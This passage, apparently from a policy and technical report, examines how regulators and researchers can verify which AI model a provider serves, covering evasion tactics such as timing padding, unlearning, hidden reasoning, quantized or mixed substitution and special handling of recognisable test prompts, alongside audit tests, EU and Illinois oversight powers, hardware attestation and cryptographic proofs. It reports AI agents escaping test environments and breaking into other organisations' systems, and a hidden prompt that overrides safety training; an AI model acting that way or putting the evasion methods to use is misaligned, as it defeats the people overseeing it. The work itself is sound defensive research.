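A provider can hide part of its response timing, although Ellis and colleagues write that timing "cannot easily be hidden". Carlini and Nasr tested a way to do this in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), with the aim of protecting users' privacy. Techniques such as speculative decoding make a model generate predictable text faster than difficult text, and someone watching the encrypted traffic can use these differences in speed to guess a conversation's topic.

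Their defence sends one token at a fixed interval. If the next token isn't ready, the service sends an empty message, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. The provider can choose between wasted bandwidth and delay:

| Interval | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 50% to 300% | Almost none |
| 80 ms | Under 10% | 4 to 13 ms |

This works less well against an auditor than against an eavesdropper because an auditor using the service as a customer can, unlike an eavesdropper, tell empty messages from real ones. At the short interval, the auditor would still see roughly how fast the model writes. The longer interval hides more, but it limits the service to 12.5 tokens per second. That would be hard to sell in 2026, when companies charge extra for faster service.

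Delays can only make a model look larger, so they would help a provider pass off a small model as a large one. They would also save the provider money if customers put up with the wait. Making a large model look small requires running it faster, with more chips per request or special hardware. Companies already sell faster service openly, so a regulator couldn't treat unusual speed alone as suspicious.

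NightVision estimates a model's depth from how quickly response time grows as prompts get longer, so a provider could not defeat it simply by adding the same delay to every response. Random delays would mostly average out over enough measurements. But changing the chips, serving software or attention mechanism can alter the growth rate, and providers make such changes to save money.

Privacy protection may also remove the signal from prompt caching, which Gu and colleagues used to infer the design of an OpenAI embedding model. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that suppresses the differences in timing and response order that could let one customer learn about another's prompts. A provider that completely hid caching or stopped using it would prevent this inference, but without caching it would have to repeat work that the cache now saves.

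### Forgotten and refused facts

The estimates based on memorisation assume an honest provider. Nikolić, who tested models on famous texts, writes that he can "make no claims of robustness against adversarial unlearning or strategic evasion". Unlearning is further training that makes a model lose particular knowledge. If a developer used it on classic literature, perhaps because of copyright concerns, the model would complete fewer of Nikolić's fragments and look smaller. Filters that stop a model from reproducing books would have a similar effect.

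Nikolić gives only minimum sizes for closed models, so a lower score would make his result less informative but not false. For example, if a model with 1 trillion parameters scored low enough to get a minimum of 50 billion, that minimum would still be correct, but a regulator could not use it to show that a declaration of 100 billion was too low.

Li's test of obscure facts gives a point estimate, so suppressed recall makes it wrong. On his calibration line, a loss of ten percentage points reduces the estimated size by a factor of about four. Ordinary training can have a larger effect than that. With reasoning off, Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus were:

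| Model | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion |

Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to hide the size of its models. Developers train models to admit uncertainty because customers dislike invented facts.

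A tester can count refusals, but unlearning would be harder to notice, because a model that has lost a fact looks like one that never learned it. Li suggests that different prompts might recover facts that a model has learned but refuses to output, though he lists this as an open question.

Suppressing the model's answers to one published set of questions might barely reduce its usefulness, since few customers need facts such as the founding year of an obscure museum. But new questions would expose the change. To lower the score on any set of obscure questions, the provider would have to damage the model's general knowledge, which customers would be more likely to notice.

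### Added search and hidden reasoning

A provider could raise a small model's score by letting it search the web before answering. If the search results were good, the score would reveal almost nothing about the model's number of parameters. Each search would cost money and usually add a delay, but many assistants already search to make their answers more accurate.

Li doubts that any service did this in his tests, because even the best models scored poorly on his hardest questions. That argument will weaken as models memorise more.

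Hidden reasoning can also raise a score. In Li's comparison, it helped most with questions of medium difficulty and not at all with the hardest. This suggests that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't supply facts it never learned. The average gain was small, but Claude Opus 4.1 gained 14.6 percentage points, enough to make its estimated size about eight times larger.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem for Nikolić's minimum size estimates than suppressed recall, because it could push an estimate above the model's true size. He therefore requires reasoning to be off, but the tester has to trust that the provider's setting actually turns it off. Extra reasoning takes time and computing power, so a provider that used it secretly would have to absorb the cost or add it to the customer's bill.

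### Quantized and mixed answers

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examines how a provider could secretly replace a declared model with a cheaper one and evade tests of the model's identity. It considers providers that serve a quantized copy of the declared model, mix genuine answers with substitutes, or give recognisable test questions special treatment.

A provider could defeat text classifiers by quantizing its model, which makes the model cheaper to run and barely changes the text it writes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the original model's answers from those of its quantized version, but accuracy stayed near 50%, about the same as guessing. Many honest hosts also quantize to save money, so whether this counts as cheating depends on what they declared.

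A provider can weaken tests that compare whole distributions of answers by using a substitute model for only some requests. In Model Equality Testing, the difference D between the service and the reference model is proportional to the square of the share of substituted answers. If D is 6 when the substitute answers every request, it is 1.5 when the substitute answers half of them and only 0.06 when it answers a tenth. The random variation stays about the same, so a small share of substituted answers is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues found that these tests lost power as the share of genuine answers rose.

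A provider that replaces only a small share of answers to avoid detection gives up most of the profit from cheating. If the substitute model costs a fifth as much to run, replacing every answer saves 80% of the running cost, but replacing a tenth of them saves only 8%.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces RUT, a test designed partly to cope with mixing. The tester sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to a trusted copy of the declared model. RUT scores how unusual each answer is for the declared model, then ranks the service's answer against the other 100. If the service runs the declared model, its ranks across prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

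Zhu and colleagues simulated every level of mixing, from no substitution to complete substitution, and averaged the power over all of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a useless test would score about 0.05. Both tests in this comparison could send 100 requests to the service:

| Declared model | What the provider secretly served | RUT | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit version | 0.64 | 0.63 |
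| Mistral 7B | 4-bit version | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4-bit version | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8-bit version | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 8-bit version | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8-bit version | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | The same model with a hidden prompt to ignore its safety training | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.80 |

RUT was better than Model Equality Testing at detecting most 4-bit versions, but both tests missed nearly all the 8-bit ones. The comparison is a little unfair to Model Equality Testing, which had only 10 prompts with 10 answers each, fewer than its developers used. The hidden prompt was much easier to detect. This is encouraging because a regulator would worry more about a provider that weakened a model's safety training than about one that saved memory.

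In the later version of their paper, Cai and colleagues concluded that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". They argued that text comparisons need many requests and miss subtle changes, and that log probabilities normally vary too much in a live service for comparisons to work. They recommended hardware-based verification instead.

The results for 8-bit models support this conclusion, but it is too broad for larger substitutions. API-TAIL, published the following year, usually detected a different model even when it answered only a tenth of requests. But the method treats differences in precision as honest variation, so it does not detect quantization.

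### Special treatment of test requests

Cai and colleagues also pointed out that a provider could answer recognisable test questions with the genuine model and everything else with the substitute. It would then pay for the expensive model only during tests. The tester would see the genuine model's wording, speed and knowledge, so better statistics would not help.

How easily a provider could recognise a test depends on what the requests look like and how many there are:

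| Test | Requests to one service | What they look like |
|---|---|---|
| RUT | 100 | Real users' messages, each sent once |
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 | A few prompts, each repeated about ten times |
| AgentProv | 1,000 | 20 choices between tools, each repeated 50 times |
| Li's obscure facts | 1,400 | Short questions of a similar type |
| Nikolić's famous texts | 123,000 | Fragments of 41 texts in five fixed templates |
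| NightVision's width estimate | Up to 20 billion | Short strings of unusual characters |

The tests that estimate size are generally the easiest to recognise, because ordinary customers don't ask for the next word of *Hamlet* thousands of times. The limitations section of Li's paper states that its questions should stay private, but the conclusion lists them among the released material. Public questions can also enter a later model's training data by accident and raise its score.

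The best-known case of special treatment is Volkswagen's. From 2009, the company sold diesel cars with software that detected the standard conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring cars' emissions in normal traffic with portable instruments.

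Their approach is like testing an AI service with ordinary requests, but their instruments measured the exhaust directly, and the car's software couldn't change the reading. Auditors of closed models don't have this advantage, because the provider controls everything an outsider measures. The provider can also see which account sent each request.

### Replies that researchers have tested or proposed

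Researchers already test services unannounced through ordinary accounts, as in the audits of Llama hosts and unofficial resellers. Those audits don't show how well the approach works against a provider that is looking for testers. A regulator would also have to keep its accounts secret.

RUT's use of realistic prompts is the most developed defence against providers that treat test prompts differently. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If a provider can't tell these prompts from its customers' requests, it has to serve the genuine model to everyone or risk being caught. Model Equality Testing repeats prompts, which gives the provider a pattern to look for.

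The researchers tested RUT against random mixing, but not against a provider that knew how the test worked and used that knowledge to choose which requests to substitute. They name testing this as the next step.

Using many kinds of prompts makes a test harder to recognise but can also weaken it. Against the 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, RUT's average power was 0.39 on conversations, 0.30 on mathematics problems and only 0.14 on programming tasks. For memorisation tests, Li proposes generating new questions about different people and places, which he estimates would take a few hours of computing. This would defeat a provider that had prepared for the published questions, though nobody has tried it against such a provider.

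Auditors could also compare several kinds of evidence. A provider passing off a small model as a large one would then have to match the large model's speed, knowledge of obscure facts and writing style. Li suggests that combining his estimates with evidence about running costs could narrow the range, but he has not done this. AgentProv, a tested alternative to comparing text, compares models' choices of tools. According to Wang and colleagues, it also suits services that return only a structured action, without text, when a model calls a tool. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the summaries that some services show of a model's hidden reasoning.

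Checking several kinds of evidence helps most against a provider that has disguised only one. It would not help if the provider recognised the tester and switched to the model it claims to run, because all the evidence would then be genuine.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires the provider to support cryptographic checks on a small fraction of its requests. In the paper's experiments, these checks reliably distinguished honest from dishonest operation and reduced the service's capacity by less than 1%. But the method needs the provider's cooperation, so it is not an outside test.

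Legal penalties could discourage evasion even where tests can't reliably detect it, but nobody has measured how well they would deter AI providers. Investigators would also have to distinguish deliberate deception from accidents. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, Model Equality Testing flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of its answers. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials. A dishonest provider could blame a discrepancy on a similar fault.

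Volkswagen did much the same. For more than a year it attributed the road results to technical problems. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators said they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

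## What regulators could do with outside evidence

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand a provider's documents and, under some conditions, access to the model itself, including its weights. It therefore needs outside tests less for finding out a model's size or design. It could still use them to decide which companies to question, and to check that the public gets the same model its experts inspected. Researchers and foreign authorities without such powers have few options besides outside tests.

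### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out the first power, which lets the Commission, including its AI Office, request a provider's technical documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Christoph puts the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the power covers more than technical documentation, the AI Office could ask for facts that the *Model Documentation Form* leaves out, such as a model's width or number of active parameters.

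Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do this when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The second ground applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, mostly because their training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If a provider had understated its compute to stay out of that class, the AI Office would normally have to request documents and find them insufficient before it could evaluate the model.

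The details of access are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. Several of its provisions would remove obstacles that outside testers face:

| What the Commission may require | Obstacle for outside testers |
|---|---|
| Model weights and source code | They have to estimate a model's dimensions from its behaviour |
| Access to the hosting infrastructure | They don't know the chips, software or quantization |
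| Power to inspect and change the system's state while using the model | They can't see hidden prompts and filters |
| Minimum performance, latency and throughput | Slow responses and usage limits can make large tests impractical |
| No logging of the Commission's access | The provider can study the test questions |

The AI Office can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, but only when that much access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

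A formal request also warns the provider. Switching off the logs would stop the provider from recording the questions, but it would still know about the evaluation, and its staff would set up the access. A dishonest provider could connect the evaluators to a different model from the one its customers use. An unannounced test through an ordinary account doesn't warn the provider, but it gives the tester far less access. The AI Office could use both methods, because weights obtained under Article 92 would provide the trusted reference that tests like API-TAIL need.

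The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Finding suitable experts may be difficult, since very few people are qualified to evaluate leading models, according to Christoph. Some of them have presumably worked for the companies.

### How the EU has used these powers

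By early December 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information, but there was no public report of an evaluation under Article 92.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the first requests, which the AI Office sent in August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to external evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

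In October the Commission sent further requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

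None of these reports mentions the AI Office asking about a model's size, architecture or training compute, though it may have done so, since its requests are not public. Its reported priorities are security and incidents, which black-box tests can do little to check. For example, customers can't see what a company's agents do during internal testing. It is also uncertain how far the law covers such testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted this uncertainty about models that escape from a test environment.

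### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audits start in 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

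The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which are the published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

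A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. The developer may ban copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The bill does not specifically mention access to model weights.

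Illinois may have trouble finding enough auditors for the audits of AI developers that its law requires. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

The audit also can't catch a developer that wrongly claims to be below the compute threshold, because that developer would never hire an auditor. Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to help unless the claim is far from the truth. The Act's whistleblower protections may be more useful, since employees could know how much compute a training run took.

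### What outside tests add to documents

A regulator that can demand documents still has to decide which providers to ask. Christoph reports that the AI Office unit for models with systemic risk is small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to expand the supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030. Some identity tests cost less than a dollar per service, so a small team could run them on many services and question only the providers with odd results.

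Researchers and customers can also bring evidence to the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the office, can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. It can also issue an alert about systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

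Outside tests can also help check the documents themselves. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three nonprofits and their supporters pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to develop the ability to verify claims such as those about compute use. Black-box tests would help little with compute but could help check some claims about model size and design.

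Outsiders can rarely use Erdil's speed limit for dense models because they don't know which chips a provider uses, but the AI Office could ask the provider. If the service generated text faster than the declared model could on those chips, the provider would have to explain why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a new serving technique.

Documentation and evaluations can both go out of date. If the AI Office regularly compared a service's current answers with its earlier ones, a clear change would give it reason to ask what the provider had altered and whether it had updated its documentation. Without such tests, the AI Office would have to send new requests regularly or trust the provider to report changes.

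Test results could remain useful to regulators for years. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the day the conduct took place or, if it continued, the day it stopped. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Providers also have to keep old documentation for ten years.

People outside the AI Office need black-box tests more than the Office does. Universities and business customers can open an account and run the tests, and a government whose laws don't require disclosure may be able to as well. They can publish their results, but they usually have no official figure to check them against.

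### What a minimum or maximum can refute

Outside evidence about size often sets a limit instead of giving an exact figure. A minimum, such as those from Nikolić's test, can refute a claim that a model is small but can't confirm a claim that it is very large. For a maximum, the reverse is true. Several of the published methods work in one direction only:

| Evidence | What it shows, if the method is sound | Claim it could refute |
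|---|---|---|
| Recall of famous texts | A minimum number of total parameters | The model is small |
| Fast generation on known chips | A maximum size for a dense model | It is a large dense model |
| A low price | A rough maximum size, if the provider isn't losing money | The model is extremely large |
| Reuse of cached text by an embedding model | Each token depends only on earlier text | The model is an encoder |

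A company trying to avoid regulation would want its model to look small, so a regulator would mainly need lower bounds on its size. A customer would need upper bounds, because a reseller passing off a cheap model as an expensive one would want it to look large.

Refuting a declared size doesn't show that training compute crossed a threshold. Suppose a provider declares a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute is

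6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the EU threshold. A reliable minimum of 400 billion total parameters would prove that the declared size was false. But the real model could be a mixture of experts that uses only 20 billion parameters for each token. With the same amount of text, its compute would be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, even less than the declaration implied. The AI Office would have grounds to pursue the provider for false documentation, but it would need other evidence to show that the model was above the threshold.

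All this assumes that the minimum is correct. One of Nikolić's 16 minimums for open mixture-of-experts models was probably about 7% too high. A minimum of 400 billion parameters is therefore not enough to treat a declaration of 390 billion as false. A declaration of 70 billion would be much harder to explain. Hidden reasoning or web search could also raise the minimum above the model's true size, so the AI Office should first use its powers to find out whether the service had either switched on.

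A minimum and a maximum could support a declaration if they were close to each other. For GPT-4o, Nikolić's minimum is 111 billion parameters and MIRI's price-based maximum is 2 trillion, so any declaration within this 18-fold range would fit both.

### What a failed test is worth

Identity tests give a statistical result, and its meaning depends on how common dishonesty is. Suppose a regulator tests 100 services, of which 5 are dishonest. The test detects 69% of dishonest services and flags 6.9% of honest ones. These figures come from API-TAIL's results. On average, the regulator would flag

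5 × 0.69 = 3.45 dishonest services

95 × 0.069 = 6.56 honest services

The test would flag about 3 dishonest services and 7 honest ones, so a flagged service would have about a one in three chance of being dishonest, even though the test is right about 92% of the time overall. The regulator would also clear one or two dishonest services.

With the same test, the result changes a lot with the share of dishonest services:

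| Dishonest services among 100 | Dishonest services flagged | Honest services flagged | Chance that a flagged service is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.83 | 9% |
| 5 | 3.45 | 6.56 | 34% |
| 30 | 20.7 | 4.83 | 81% |

The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (power / false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio is 0.69 / 0.069, or 10, so each flag multiplies the odds of dishonesty by ten. Odds of 5 to 95 become 50 to 95, which is the same one-in-three chance.

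These error rates are illustrative. The 6.9% was the highest false-alarm rate among the 26 services in the API-TAIL study that appeared honest. If the average were 2%, the regulator in the example would flag about 2 honest services, and about 64% of the flags would be correct. But the test's power to detect one realistic substitute fell to zero.

A regulator could raise the share of correct flags by testing services that are already under suspicion, for example because several customers have complained. If 30% of those services were dishonest, about four in five flags would be correct. This is a good reason to use the AI Office's complaint and reporting channels to choose what to test.

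A second flag from the same test would be weaker evidence than the first, because many false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a system prompt that the provider adds to every request. If the errors were independent, the second flag would multiply the odds by ten again and raise the chance of dishonesty from 34% to 84%. But a tester who didn't know about the prompt could repeat the test many times and become more and more confident that an honest provider was dishonest.

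A single flag of this kind justifies asking the provider questions, but not a fine or a public accusation, which in the first example would be wrong about two times in three. The AI Office could send a request under Article 91 asking which model versions, hidden prompts and quantization the provider used on the test dates. An honest provider could answer this with modest effort.

The AI Office would need much more than a flag to impose a fine. It sends its preliminary findings to the provider, which has at least 21 days to respond. The provider can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts redacted. If the case relied on a black-box test, the provider could examine the method and dispute it. The AI Office might also have to reveal enough about its questions to make the test less useful in future.

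### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

One argument for outside testing is that it doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. Anyone can repeat a test and publish the result. Gao and colleagues tested hosts of Llama models, and other researchers audited unofficial resellers, without needing permission from the companies they tested. Outside testing also examines what customers receive, which may differ from what a company shows an invited auditor.

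*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposing case, arguing that auditors with access to a model's weights and internal computations can attack it more effectively, interpret its behaviour better and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. Auditors also learn a lot from information about how the company trained and deployed the model, such as its code, data, documentation and internal test results. The paper is mainly about finding safety problems, where a black-box tester can easily miss a dangerous behaviour by not asking the right question.

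Their argument is even stronger for claims about size and compute, because an auditor with the weights and the company's training records doesn't have to rely on rough outside estimates.

Work on auditing in 2026 has moved further towards inside access. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues with AVERI, defines such audits as relying on deep, secure access to non-public information, so a purely black-box test does not count as one. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system up to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

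The AI Office is looking at a similar idea. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent experts have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The topics include access to training data and to models that the company uses only internally, neither of which a customer can examine. The workshop will also discuss when a company may redact or delay an evaluator's report. Outside testers don't have that problem because the company doesn't have the same control over what they publish.

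The case for inside access is convincing for claims about size, design and compute. It is weaker for claims about which model the public service runs, because an auditor who has studied the weights still has to find out whether the service uses them. A regulator could check the company's servers, but it would have to do so repeatedly. Outside tests are a much cheaper way to look for changes between visits.

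### Trade secrets and terms of service

Trade secrets restrict what the AI Office can publish more than what it can examine. A provider can't refuse a valid request for weights merely because they are secret. The implementing regulation generally forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets obtained in its proceedings, and outside experts must keep information confidential and maintain security protocols. The public may therefore learn that a declaration was false without learning the true figure.

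Independent researchers are in a less secure position. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets people discover a secret by studying or testing a product that is publicly available or that they lawfully possess, but a valid contract can restrict this. American federal law doesn't count reverse engineering as an improper way to acquire a secret. It is less clear how these rules apply to a model that customers can query but never possess.

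Providers also limit outside testing through their contracts. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have prohibited customers from reverse engineering its models or trying to discover their underlying components. Measuring a model's width could arguably breach such a term, even if the researcher only wanted to check a public claim. Comparing a service's answers with those of a reference model is less obviously a breach, since the tester doesn't extract anything about the design. A company that objects can close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

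A researcher can ask the company for permission, as Carlini and colleagues did, but may then have to keep some of the results secret.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing problems. The proposal focuses on safety research, so a company that adopted it might still forbid attempts to measure a model's size.

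Regulators may also need clearer authority to test models covertly. EU product-safety law lets market surveillance authorities buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act have no equivalent clause for general-purpose models. An AI Office official could open an ordinary account and question the model, but the provider might later challenge the evidence if collecting it broke the terms of service.

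## What hardware records and cryptographic proofs could establish

A provider can supply evidence about its models that no customer could collect. This requires the provider's cooperation, which the AI Office can to some extent compel. Several methods for checking which model answers customers' requests now work on models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Methods for checking training compute are much less developed. The first language model whose training anyone can replay exactly used about 2,600 times less compute than the EU threshold.

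### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software or model it is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. As a server starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. The software can then hash the model's weights as it loads them.
3. The chip signs the hashes, and a regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.
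4. The regulator compares the hashes with those of the software and weights it has already inspected.

A match verifies the model's identity and, since the regulator has already inspected the weights, its architecture and parameter count. It does not show how much compute went into training. The regulator also needs to know that customers' requests reach the attested server. The server could show this by signing its answers with a key that never leaves it.

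Attestation is part of a set of chip features called confidential computing, which also encrypt data so that the server's owner can't read it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai measured how much these features slow NVIDIA's B200 chips by running the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured service lost only 1% to 3% of its throughput, but standard software lost 30% to 40%. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B on the older H200, in which the slowdown shrank as prompts got longer and batches got larger, so a busy service should lose the least.

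The regulator has to trust the chip maker, which designs the hardware and vouches for the keys. It also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the chips, which usually sit in a building controlled by the provider or its contractor. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA lists sophisticated physical attacks among the threats the H100 does not protect against. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of this kind of protection. The UK's AI Security Institute has nevertheless used some of these versions in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. The protection may be good enough for checking a company that would face a large fine if caught cheating, but probably not for checking a government determined to cheat on a treaty.

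### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. After the model answers a prompt, the provider's software expresses the computation as a huge set of equations and combines them using random numbers that the provider can't choose. The verifier checks the combined result, and the check will almost certainly fail if any step of the computation was wrong.

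The guarantee depends on mathematics instead of a chip maker, but proofs have been extremely slow. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, collected the figures for the first two systems in this table. The other two date from 2026:

| System | Largest model tested | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' compiler | Llama 2 7B | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 803 seconds for one pass through the model |
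| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion total parameters, 16 billion active) | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

The systems ran on different hardware and don't all prove the same thing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a speedup over zkLLM of 40 to 64 times per parameter and token, but a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so a regulator could ask for proofs of 1,000 randomly chosen answers to requests of that size for about $64.

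Sable has two serious limitations as a check on closed models. The first is that its proofs cover an exact integer version of the model, because ordinary rounding differs between systems. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token was the same in both versions only 86.3% of the time. The provider would have to serve the integer version to customers, since the proof does not cover the original. On two Qwen3 models, the integer version stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two standard tests, so customers might accept it.

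The second limitation is that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights and recommends the system for open models.

FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg, whose company makes the competing Sable, reports that by default each proof covers only one token and that FlashProve does not check random sampling. A provider could also cut an answer short without failing the check. The provider needs a new commitment after at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit. That design needs 32 to 64 bytes of storage per parameter, or 32 to 64 terabytes for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

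*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system for DeepSeek-V3 but benchmarks only selected components. Other schemes are much faster but prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that checks a sampled path through the network, and verification takes about 12 milliseconds. However, each proof includes the weights along that path, which a closed provider would not want to reveal.

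A valid proof shows that the model that ran is the one the provider committed to. In a system like Sable, the verifier also uses a description of the model's layers, which a regulator could compare with the declared architecture and parameter count. As with black-box identity tests, a match doesn't show that the provider described the model truthfully, so someone has to check the initial commitment against weights that the regulator has inspected. The proof also doesn't show how much compute was used to train the model.

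### Recomputing sampled answers

A trusted party can instead repeat some of the work, which takes much less computation. The provider logs its prompts, answers and settings, and the verifier runs a random sample of them through its own copy of the model. Since the answers already exist, the verifier can process all the tokens in each one at once in prefill, which typically handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decode.

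Repeating a computation to check it is difficult because the results can differ slightly even when the developer is honest. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B, with randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same request sent 1,000 times.

*TOPLOC* (2025) deals with this by comparing the model's internal values approximately. The provider saves a compact record of the 128 largest values in the last layer, and the verifier checks whether its own values are close enough. In its developers' tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC in a project that trained a model on strangers' computers. Checking an answer took as little as a hundredth of the time it took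 to generate.

Karvonen and colleagues dispute how sensitive the method is, reporting that its single threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. They also point out that a provider could write any text, run it through the declared model afterwards and submit a perfect record.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the model chose its words. The provider and verifier use the same random seed, so both add the same random numbers to the logits:

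score of token i = z_i + T × g_i

Here z_i is the token's logit, T the temperature and g_i the random number that the seed gives that token. The model picks the token with the highest score. The verifier measures how far the provider's token scores below the verifier's own top choice. Over 98% of tokens match exactly, so their gap is zero. Rounding can cause small gaps, but frequent large ones suggest a different model or different settings.

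With 300 tokens, the test distinguished 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly. It also detected 8-bit storage of intermediate results within a few thousand tokens. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen, the test had trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when honest providers could use either of two types of chip.

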